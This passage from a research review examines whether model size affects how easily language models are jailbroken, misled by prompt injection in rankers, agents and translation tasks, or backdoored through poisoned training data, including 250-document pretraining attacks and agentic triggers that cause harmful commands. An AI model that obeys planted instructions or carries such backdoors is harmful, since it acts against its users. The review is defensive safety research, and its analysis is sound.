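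The study tested how much this could matter by assuming that the judge had wrongly counted every confused reply as a success. Confused replies made up 31.1% of the output from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 12.3% from the middle one and 1.4% from the largest. Subtracting them lowers the success rate from 70.8% to 39.7% for the smallest model, from 51.2% to 38.9% for the middle one and from 12.6% to 11.2% for the largest.

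The corrected trend looks much more abrupt. It is almost flat between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and nearly all of the fall comes between 7 and 72 billion. The correction is deliberately extreme, since the judge may already have counted many of the confused replies as failures, so the true curve could lie anywhere between the corrected and uncorrected ones, or even outside them. The corrected figures alone could therefore give the false impression that robustness begins at some size above 7 billion parameters. The large models remain safer than most of the small ones with or without the correction, but the correction makes Phi-3.5-mini's advantage over other small models much less certain.

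### Studies that found no trend, or the opposite one

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the test set of the same name, reported no correlation between size and robustness within model families. The study used four attack methods to compare six families, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed substantially between families, which suggested that training data and methods mattered far more than size. The result contradicted Ganguli and colleagues (2022), who had found that larger models were generally harder to attack but had tested only three sizes.

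*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* suggests that it found a steep trend where HarmBench found none partly because it included much smaller models. That can't be the whole explanation, because its Qwen2.5 results fall most steeply between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly HarmBench's range. Its other two explanations are more plausible. One is that it used fixed templates, whereas some of HarmBench's attacks search for a prompt that works on a particular model. The other is that HarmBench used the same settings to generate every model's replies.

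Some studies have found that larger models are easier to jailbreak. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to plain requests, to a search attack and to an attack that exploits a model's written reasoning.

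| Parameters | Plain request | Search attack | Reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.4% | 33.4% | 35.5% |
| 7B | 40.9% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| 8B | 41.6% | 44.7% | 43.8% |
| 14B | 41.6% | 35.9% | 46.0% |
| 32B | 40.0% | 55.3% | 51.7% |

The rise from 33% to 55% under the search attack is weaker evidence that larger models are more vulnerable than it appears, because these models complied with 34–42% of harmful requests without an attack. The search attack added at most about 3 points at any size below 32 billion parameters, so most of the compliance measured under attack in those models would have occurred anyway. Howe and colleagues' rule of counting only failures that the attack caused would have excluded this baseline compliance.

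The search attack added 15 points at 32 billion parameters, so the largest model seems more vulnerable to it. The reasoning attack is better evidence of a trend because its advantage over plain requests grew more steadily, from 1 point to 12. Other attacks showed little or no rise beyond 7 billion parameters. The paper reports identical figures for two supposedly different attacks at all five sizes, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

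The researchers conclude that safety training has to keep pace with model size. Their data are consistent with this, but the study did not vary the training, so it can't show that better training would have prevented the rise.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailBound* that medium-sized models were the most vulnerable. They optimised attacks separately for each open model and then measured how often the finished prompts worked. The table shows their Qwen2.5 results alongside those from the twelve-model study.

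| Qwen2.5 parameters | Fixed templates | Attacks optimised for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| 1.5B | not tested | 19.8% |
| 3B | not tested | 51.2% |
| 7B | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| 14B | not tested | 71.6% |
| 32B | not tested | 26.4% |
| 72B | 12.6% | not tested |

The newer Qwen3.5 models showed a similar pattern. The success rate rose from 28.2% at 0.8 billion parameters to 71.6% at 9 billion, then fell to 45.0% at 27 billion.

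These turns would have been very hard to forecast. A line fitted to the log-odds for the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models predicts a rate of about 79% at 32 billion, three times the actual rate. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, far too small to explain the difference. The change was abrupt in the sense that it broke from the trend in the smaller models, although it made the larger model safer.

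Vulnerability might rise and then fall as models grow because they first get better at following complicated attack prompts and then get better at refusing them. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they didn't test it, and they warn against treating the pattern as evidence of a capability threshold. This explanation also doesn't show why the model with 1.5 billion parameters was safer than the next smaller and next larger models. The prompt generator may also have affected the results, because the researchers built it from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the size at which that family was most vulnerable. Qwen3.5 was most vulnerable at a different size, which suggests that the generator isn't the whole reason.

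From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, vulnerability fell by about 20 percentage points in the study that used fixed templates but rose by about 19 in the study that used optimised attacks. Some of this difference could be due to the judges. If the confused replies are removed from the template results, the smallest model's rate is 39.7%, close to the 38.4% in the other study. Wu, Wang and colleagues checked their results on the 14-billion-parameter model with a second judge, but that can't rule out judging errors that vary with model size.

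The type of attack probably matters too. A fixed template relies on a familiar trick, and larger models may have learned to refuse more of these tricks. An optimised attack searches for whatever weakness remains. This fits the capability-gap results for Qwen2.5, in which size gave much more protection against a weak attacker than a strong one. However, it doesn't explain why the optimised attacks worked so poorly on the 32-billion-parameter model.

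### Varying the depth of a single model

In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) varied how much of one model was used instead of comparing separate models. They added exits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters so that it could answer from its 15th, 18th, 21st or final (32nd) layer. They ran a search attack using 50 harmful requests from each of two test sets.

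As depth increased, the attack succeeded 4%, 12%, 12% and 28% of the time on one test set, and 2%, 0%, 12% and 28% on the other. The researchers describe a sharp jump at full depth, but the combined rates are 3%, 6%, 12% and 28%, roughly doubling at each step. In log-odds, they rise fairly evenly, from −3.5 to −2.8 to −2.0 to −0.9. The last step covers eleven layers and the others cover three each, so the log-odds rise most slowly per layer in the last step, where the jump appears to be.

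The model's knowledge did change abruptly. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 31% at layer 15 to 61% at layer 18, then hardly changed. Most of the increase in vulnerability came after layer 18, so the kind of ability that MMLU measures doesn't explain why the full model was easier to attack, though scores on some other tests kept rising with depth.

The pattern also depended on the model. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the combined success rate was already 41% at layer 15 and reached only 49% at full depth. A shortened model differs from a smaller model trained from scratch because its layers developed as part of the full model and its new exits were trained to imitate the full model's output. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how vulnerability can build up inside a model than about how it would change across a family of models of different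 sizes.

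## Whether prompt injection becomes more effective at a certain size

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but this helps little against many prompt injections, because the injected instruction isn't harmful in itself. For example, an instruction to praise a particular hotel would be acceptable if it came from the traveller using the assistant. If it came from a hotel review, the assistant would have to notice that in order to resist it. Size may therefore affect prompt injection differently from jailbreaks, and the best-known evidence that larger models are easier to attack comes from a prompt-injection test.

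### The Inverse Scaling Prize task

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes that test, a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to copy sentences and, in some versions, correct their capitalization. The prompt contains an instruction not to follow any commands in the sentences, then several sentences with the correct output for each. The last sentence contains a command, such as a request to translate a word into Spanish. The model fails if it starts to carry out the command instead of copying it.

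The test measures the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, without having it write a reply. The score is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over 1,000 examples, and a lower loss is better. In the published example, the correct output is just the first word of the sentence that the model should copy.

The results cover several series of models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, Meta's OPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Google's PaLM and some unreleased Anthropic models. Most were trained only to predict text, but some were trained further to follow instructions or act as helpful assistants.

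Loss was high for the smallest models, fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, then rose in every model series that went beyond that point. McKenzie and colleagues call this an inverted-U trend, because performance improves and then gets worse as models grow. They think the smallest models cannot copy the pattern, models near 10²¹ operations can, and larger ones begin to follow the planted command instead. As evidence, they note that the highest losses among the large models came from series with extra training to follow instructions or be helpful.

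The turning point falls between 196 and 805 million parameters for the Anthropic models and between 350 million and 1.3 billion for GPT-3 and OPT. Most series had models on both sides of it, although GPT-3 and PaLM had only one below. The exceptions were GPT-2, whose models all used less than 10²¹ operations, and Chinchilla, whose smallest model had almost reached that amount. The main Anthropic series shows the curve best, with four sizes on each side.

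McKenzie and colleagues also tested the Anthropic models at 15 points during training. The larger models got better at the task and then worse, while the smaller ones only got better, perhaps because their training ended before their performance would have started to fall. This suggests that the reversal depends on how much a model has learned, not just on its parameter count.

The choice of metric cannot explain the reversal, because the score is continuous and the trend changes direction. Extending the early fall in loss would have led to a prediction that resistance would keep improving, so the change was abrupt in the sense that the smaller models' results gave no sign of it.

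However, McKenzie and colleagues warn that loss can also rise because a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct word a probability of 40% and a wrong word 60%, while a larger model gives them 1% and 99%. If the models always write their most likely word, both get it wrong, but the loss rises from 0.92 to 4.61. Average loss can even rise while more attacks fail. A model that gives the correct word 50% on each of ten sentences has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives it 99% on nine sentences and 0.01% on the tenth has an average loss of 0.93, although it gets only one sentence wrong. Loss on this task therefore doesn't show what share of attacks would succeed.

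In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether such trends continue in larger models. Their largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly five times as many as any model in the original contest. On six of the eleven prize-winning tasks, performance fell and then recovered as models grew, a U-shaped trend. Prompt injection was one of four tasks on which performance did not recover. When they added one solved example to the prompt, the injection task became U-shaped too, but the largest model still did little or no better than the smallest.

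Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, used about 700 times as much training compute as the turning point of 10²¹ operations. If that point is a threshold, models in use today are well above it.

### Obeying an instruction and knowing whose it is

Following a planted instruction takes the same skill as following a legitimate one. An assistant that can praise a hotel when the traveller asks can also do so when someone plants that instruction in a review. Knowing which instructions to ignore is a further skill, and it may develop later or not at all.

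The order in which models gain these skills could explain the different curves. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a U-shaped trend appears when a task contains an easier "distractor task". Small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones learn to ignore it. In the injection task, the correct behaviour seems to be the easier one, because copying a pattern takes less skill than obeying a command. So smaller models succeed by copying, and larger ones start to fail once they can follow the injected command. If still larger models learn to tell the two kinds of instruction apart, their performance should improve again.

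Results from *INFUSE* suggest that completing tasks and ignoring planted instructions are separate skills. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but it often carried out the planted instructions too, treating them as a necessary part of the work. Without attacks, GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.4 both completed 92.5% of tasks, but a judge model found that attacks influenced GPT-5 about twice as often as GPT-5.4. The gap was smaller when the researchers looked for concrete traces of a successful attack, such as a stolen file, with rates of 25.8% for GPT-5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.4.

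Models can also obey a command that their internal states mark as not meant for them. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal states of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B whether a command was an instruction to carry out or part of a text to process, such as a note to summarise. The classifiers scored about 0.92 for both models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

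Yu and colleagues then shifted Qwen's internal state away from the pattern for instructions. In a simulated workplace chat, this lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. The way the model internally represents a command's role therefore doesn't seem to determine whether the model follows it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages and found six cases in which a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it.

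The ability to register the difference between the two kinds of command doesn't seem to appear at a particular size either, at least among recent models. In an easier version of the classifier test, Yu and colleagues separated the two kinds perfectly in all five Qwen2.5 models they tried, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters.

### Translation under injection

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, tested whether the inverse trend appears in a more realistic task. They asked six model families, each in three or four sizes, to translate 817 questions. For the attack, they added a line before each question instructing the model to answer it instead of translating it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark.

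When GPT-3 and its instruction-trained version, InstructGPT, translated from English into German or French, their resistance to prompt injection peaked at a middle size, then fell sharply in larger models. Two GPT-3.5 models of the same size as the largest InstructGPT model reversed that fall, so size alone cannot have caused it.

Across models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 got steadily worse at translating questions that included a prompt injection. Only the translations into English are useful evidence, because when translating from English, the models mostly repeated the question and got credit for its question mark. Llama 2 also got worse with size on questions without an attack, so the injection probably didn't cause all of the decline.

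When the prompt included one translated example, Llama 2's inverse trend disappeared. Resistance either rose with model size or dipped slightly at the middle size before recovering. The example made the user's task clearer without reducing the models' ability to follow instructions, so the inverse trend was partly a result of how the tester wrote the prompt. Prompts have a large effect on newer models too. In *INFUSE*, adding explicit warnings about planted instructions lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%, on tasks where attacks usually worked.

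### Models that rank documents

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* provides the clearest recent evidence that larger models can be easier to mislead. The researchers asked models which of several documents best answered a search query, then planted an instruction in a document the model had not chosen. An attack counted as successful if the model switched to that document. One attack ordered the model to choose the document, and the other gave it a new definition of relevance.

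The table shows success rates when the instruction came at the end of the document. The last column gives the model's ranking quality without an attack, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard keyword search scored 0.51.

| Model | Direct order, two documents | New definition, two documents | New definition, four documents | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.23 |
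| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 39.0% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 90.5% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 36.8% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 70.6% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 83.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 0.72 |

In the Gemma 3 family, vulnerability mostly rises with size. But the smallest model ranks documents much worse than a keyword search does, so its resistance to attack means little. Excluding it leaves only three sizes, and most of the remaining rise comes between 4 and 12 billion parameters.

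The trend in Qwen3 is much less regular. With the new definition and two documents, the success rate jumps from 8.0% at 8 billion parameters to 98.2% at 14 billion, or from −2.4 to +4.0 in log-odds. The researchers ran about 4,100 comparisons per model, so luck in the choice of documents can't explain this jump.

A new capability is also unlikely to explain the jump. When the 8-billion-parameter model chose among four documents, the same attack succeeded 83.8% of the time, so the model could already follow the planted instruction. With four documents, the success rate rises as models grow, but without any large jump. Something about comparing two documents seems to have protected the 8-billion-parameter model. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because an earlier study by Qian and colleagues (2025) measured 26.8% rather than 8.0% for the same model and attack.

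Flan-T5, an older family with a different design, shows that a model can rank well without obeying planted instructions. Its versions with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters scored 0.66 and 0.69 for ranking quality, but the direct order succeeded only about 4% of the time with two documents. Qwen3 0.6B was a worse ranker and almost always obeyed. The researchers suggest that Flan-T5's design helps because the model reads the whole input in both directions, which may give less weight to an instruction at the end.

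### Five sizes of Qwen2.5

Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on 480 prompts, made by placing 40 planted instructions in different surroundings. The table also shows how often each model did the ordinary task correctly when there was no attack.

| Parameters | Ordinary task | Attack success rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
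| 14B | 100% | 42.5% |

Vulnerability seems to peak at 7 billion parameters, but the evidence for a peak is weak. The two largest models differ by only 4.5 percentage points, and with 480 prompts per model, a difference of less than about 6 points could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also ran the 14-billion-parameter model in a compressed form, which may have changed its behaviour. In a separate test of the 7-billion-parameter model, making its replies more random raised the success rate from 46.0% to 52.1%, a larger change than the fall after the supposed peak.

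The rise up to 7 billion parameters is more convincing but modest. The odds of success nearly double as the parameter count grows about fifteenfold. Llama 3.1 8B was less vulnerable than every Qwen2.5 model, at 27.1%, although it did the ordinary task perfectly. Yu and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone doesn't explain vulnerability.

### Larger and smaller agents

*INFUSE* tested agents on 40 computer tasks, such as fixing software or organising files. The researchers measured attack success by using a judge model to assess whether the planted instruction had influenced the agent's actions, and by automatically checking for concrete traces of a successful attack.

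| Model | ASR, judge | ASR, automatic check | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% | 14.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% |

The larger model was safer in the Llama and Gemma pairs but more vulnerable in the Qwen2.5 pair. The Gemma result doesn't necessarily conflict with the ranking study, where most of the rise came below 12 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 result makes a peak at 7 billion look less likely, though the two studies used very different attacks.

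The smallest Llama model could rarely complete its assigned task, but the judge found that attacks often influenced it. Its disadvantage compared with the larger model shrinks from 7.9 percentage points to 2.3 under the automatic check. Small models may be easy to distract but less able to complete the attacker's task.

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) used notices to pilots and found no visible difference by model size. Attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 63.2% on a newer one with 70 billion. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the rates were 57.1% at 20 billion and 56.7% at 120 billion. About 140 tests per model could have failed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but they would probably have shown a steep trend over this range.

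Small models did worst in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which used 100 injections that people had placed on public web pages. When summarising these pages, small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, medium models in 0.6% and large models in 1.2%. The difference between medium models (12 of 2,000 runs) and large models (14 of 1,200) could be chance. Each size group also mixed several model families, so differences in training may explain part of the small models' disadvantage.

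Most of these injections were invisible to human readers, but the page's code often showed that they were hidden. When the researchers removed the code and gave the models only plain text, the injections succeeded 8.0% of the time against small models and 2.4–3.4% of the time against the other groups. With the code present, some small models failed because the page was too long for them, so a low success rate did not always mean that they had resisted the injection.

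### A threshold, a peak or noise

The Inverse Scaling Prize result is the best evidence for a change at a particular scale. It appeared in several series of models, and the tests during training also support it. But the result is a turning point in a continuous score, and the test did not show that models just below that point were immune to attack.

The later peaks and dips are much weaker evidence, because they often appear by chance in short series. If size had no effect and the results for three models fell in random order, the middle model would have the highest or lowest success rate two times out of three. With four sizes, a single peak or dip in the middle would appear half the time. Sun and Miceli-Barone found a clear U-shaped trend under attack in the chat version of Llama 2, which came in only three sizes.

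In the better series, vulnerability rises as small models become able to follow instructions reliably. The rise is strong in Gemma 3 and weaker in Qwen2.5, but Qwen3 0.6B already followed almost every direct order. Above roughly 10 billion parameters, the direction of the trend varies between families and tests.

McKenzie and colleagues predicted in 2023 that larger models would probably keep becoming more vulnerable to prompt injection, because training did not distinguish instructions from other text. They also said developers could reduce the problem by marking the separate parts of a prompt during training. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, however, the most capable of the three Claude 4.5 models was the hardest to mislead, so the prediction has not held for every model family.

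## Whether poisoning and hidden triggers depend on model size or on the number of poisoned examples

Poisoning happens during training, so it could become harder or easier as models grow. Larger models usually train on more clean text, which might dilute the poisoned examples, but they also tend to learn more from each example.

### Why researchers expected poisoning to get harder

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The most efficient amount of training text grows with model size, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If a poisoned document has about 1,700 tokens, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and 155,000 for one with 13 billion. Large models seemed safer because few attackers could plant that many documents.

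Theoretical work supported the same view. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the most efficient learning method for a task needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, the best defence can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the training set. With a training set ten times as large, the defence could therefore tolerate ten times as many. They also describe earlier work by Gao and colleagues suggesting that developers can defend against poisoning if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. If so, a fixed number of poisoned examples should stop being a threat once the training set is large enough.

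However, these results concern how well the best possible defence could protect a classifier. Ordinary language model training includes no such defence, so a small, fixed number of poisoned examples might still work.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. They trained four model sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and trained each version with three random seeds.

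The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behavior is harmless, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | 100 documents | 250 documents |
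|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | failed | worked |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | failed | worked |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | failed | worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | failed | worked |

All of the models could be backdoored with 250 poisoned documents, even though the poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, when they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

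The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were trained on half and double the usual data, and they were no harder to poison with four times as much clean text. This is evidence against the idea that larger models simply learn faster by just enough to make up for dilution, because a model of fixed size would then become harder to poison as clean text increased. A plausible reason the extra text made no difference is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little evidence against what the poisoned documents taught it.

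The cut-off of 50 doesn't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 failed. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in every model, so a cut-off of 150 would have given the same successes. But perplexity can make a gradual change look sudden, because it is the exponential of the loss per token. If the loss rises in equal steps from 3 to 4 to 5 to 6, perplexity goes from 20 to 55 to 148 to 403. The experiment also didn't test any number of documents between 100 and 250, so it can't show how steep the rise is.

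In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the set of examples used for one update of the model, the attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed. They suspect the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

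Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to plant the same number of documents. Their experiments show only that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as models grew. Whether planting them gets easier also depends on how developers collect and filter their data.

The result may not extend to the largest current models. Souly and colleagues trained their models on at most 40 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900. In Llama's training set, 250 documents would make up about 3 tokens in every 100 million, less than a fiftieth of the smallest share in the main experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach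 a leading model to steal data.

### How much clean data matters in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which n is the size of the training set and β is the poison dose:

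ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The table shows the success rates that this formula gives.

| Poison dose | 1,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

Extra clean data makes the attack less successful, especially when there are few poisoned examples, but an attacker could make up for a hundredfold increase in clean data with three or four more poisoned examples. In the formula, success rises smoothly with the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be used far outside the range they tested.

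They repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, mattered more. Lowering it sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. That number is therefore roughly constant only for a particular way of training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), another study of poisoned fine-tuning, also notes that a few tens of examples have often been enough.

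A backdoor can fade if training continues on clean data. The success rate fell slowly in the Pythia experiments, but it fell almost to zero in the Llama experiments when all the poisoned examples came at the start and about 100,000 clean ones followed. Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. After GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. Similar training almost completely removed the backdoor from Pythia. These results probably overstate how well ordinary safety training would work, because a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would be unlikely to choose such targeted examples.

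### Larger models given the same dose

Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together in their main comparison, whereas Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed only model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data in this later training.

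The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command when its input contained a trigger. One trigger was a string of characters that almost never occurs in normal text, and the other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts worked.

| Parameters | Natural trigger | Log-odds | Rare trigger | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
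| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | −1.9 | 2.1% | −3.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | +0.1 | 4.0% | −3.2 |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | +2.5 | 10.5% | −2.1 |

The success rate for the natural trigger rises much more steadily in log-odds than in percentages, which on their own could suggest that the vulnerability emerges at around 2 billion parameters. The rise is steep, but the results from the two smaller models roughly predict it. A line through their log-odds, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts a success rate of about 84% for the largest model, not far below the actual 93%. For the rare trigger, the same method predicts about 7%, compared with an actual rate of 10.5%.

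Counting a success whenever at least one of 32 attempts works also inflates the rates. If the attempts were independent, the natural trigger would have worked on about 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% of single attempts. Size would still have made a large difference, but the trigger would usually have failed on any one attempt, even with the largest model.

This experiment partly answers the objection that researchers had shown only harmless backdoors, but it used far more poisoned text: about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The attack still sometimes worked on the 4-billion-parameter model when the poisoning rate was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. The effect of poisoning on larger models remains as uncertain as before, because the largest model in this experiment was less than a third the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues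 tested.

The backdoor also survived the clean training. With the largest model and the natural trigger, it worked 92.0% of the time after the agent learned from example conversations, 91.3% after safety training and 92.7% after practice on computer tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

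Studies of fine-tuning have also mostly found that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models treat negative text as positive whenever it mentioned a chosen name. The error rate was about 40% at 770 million parameters and almost 100% at both 3 and 11 billion. But in a second test, which made models give useless answers, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected. These results leave the trend uncertain because they cover only three model sizes and vary noticeably between training runs.

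Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much broader comparison of 24 models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, up to 100 of which were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught models to answer harmful questions, another taught political bias, and the third planted a backdoor that made models insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers scored behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score changed.

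On average, larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). If the analysis used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in parameters had a moderate effect, adding about 0.15 to the score for harmful answers and 0.06 to the score for the backdoor. Because the analysis fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size, it could detect a general trend but not a threshold.

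Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful answers and political bias. Bowen and colleagues estimate at least a 96% probability that this reversal is real for both behaviours after five passes. They suggest that it may come from distillation. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison. The backdoor trend also becomes significant without Gemma 2, but this is less convincing because the researchers removed that family after seeing its results.

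OpenAI's models didn't follow a simple order either. Most of those tested failed to learn the backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned.

Bowen and colleagues also describe an experiment that fits the threshold view better. In it, Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned models to read a code, then trained them on harmful examples written in that code. GPT-4 learned the code and gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 failed to learn it. Learning the code was necessary for this attack, but the experiment again compared only two models.

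### Steep rises with dose

In poisoning research, the clearest jumps appear when model size stays fixed and the amount of poisoned data changes. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model being trained to detect prompt injections. The backdoor made the model label injections as harmless when they began with a trigger phrase. The training set had 546 clean examples.

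In a first test with one run per dose, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25. This could have been a real jump or a smooth rise measured at too few doses to tell, so Lelle ran three seeds at every dose from 15 to 24 examples.

| Poisoned examples | Average ASR | Log-odds | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | −0.8 | 9 points |
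| 17 | 39% | −0.4 | 8 points |
| 19 | 56% | +0.2 | 6 points |
| 20 | 73% | +1.0 | 17 points |
| 21 | 79% | +1.3 | 16 points |
| 22 | 69% | +0.8 | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | +2.4 | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | +2.7 | 6 points |

The apparent jump was a steep but fairly continuous rise. Results varied most between runs in the middle of the rise, where the choice of poisoned examples may have made a large difference. Each seed changed the poisoned examples, the model's starting values and the order of the data together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

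The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the trigger and the training setup. With 25 poisoned examples, a different trigger worked only 79% of the time. Lelle trained small add-on modules, called adapters, instead of changing the whole model. With the same number of poisoned examples, the original trigger worked only 53% of the time when the adapter had half the usual capacity, although that adapter did its ordinary task about as well.

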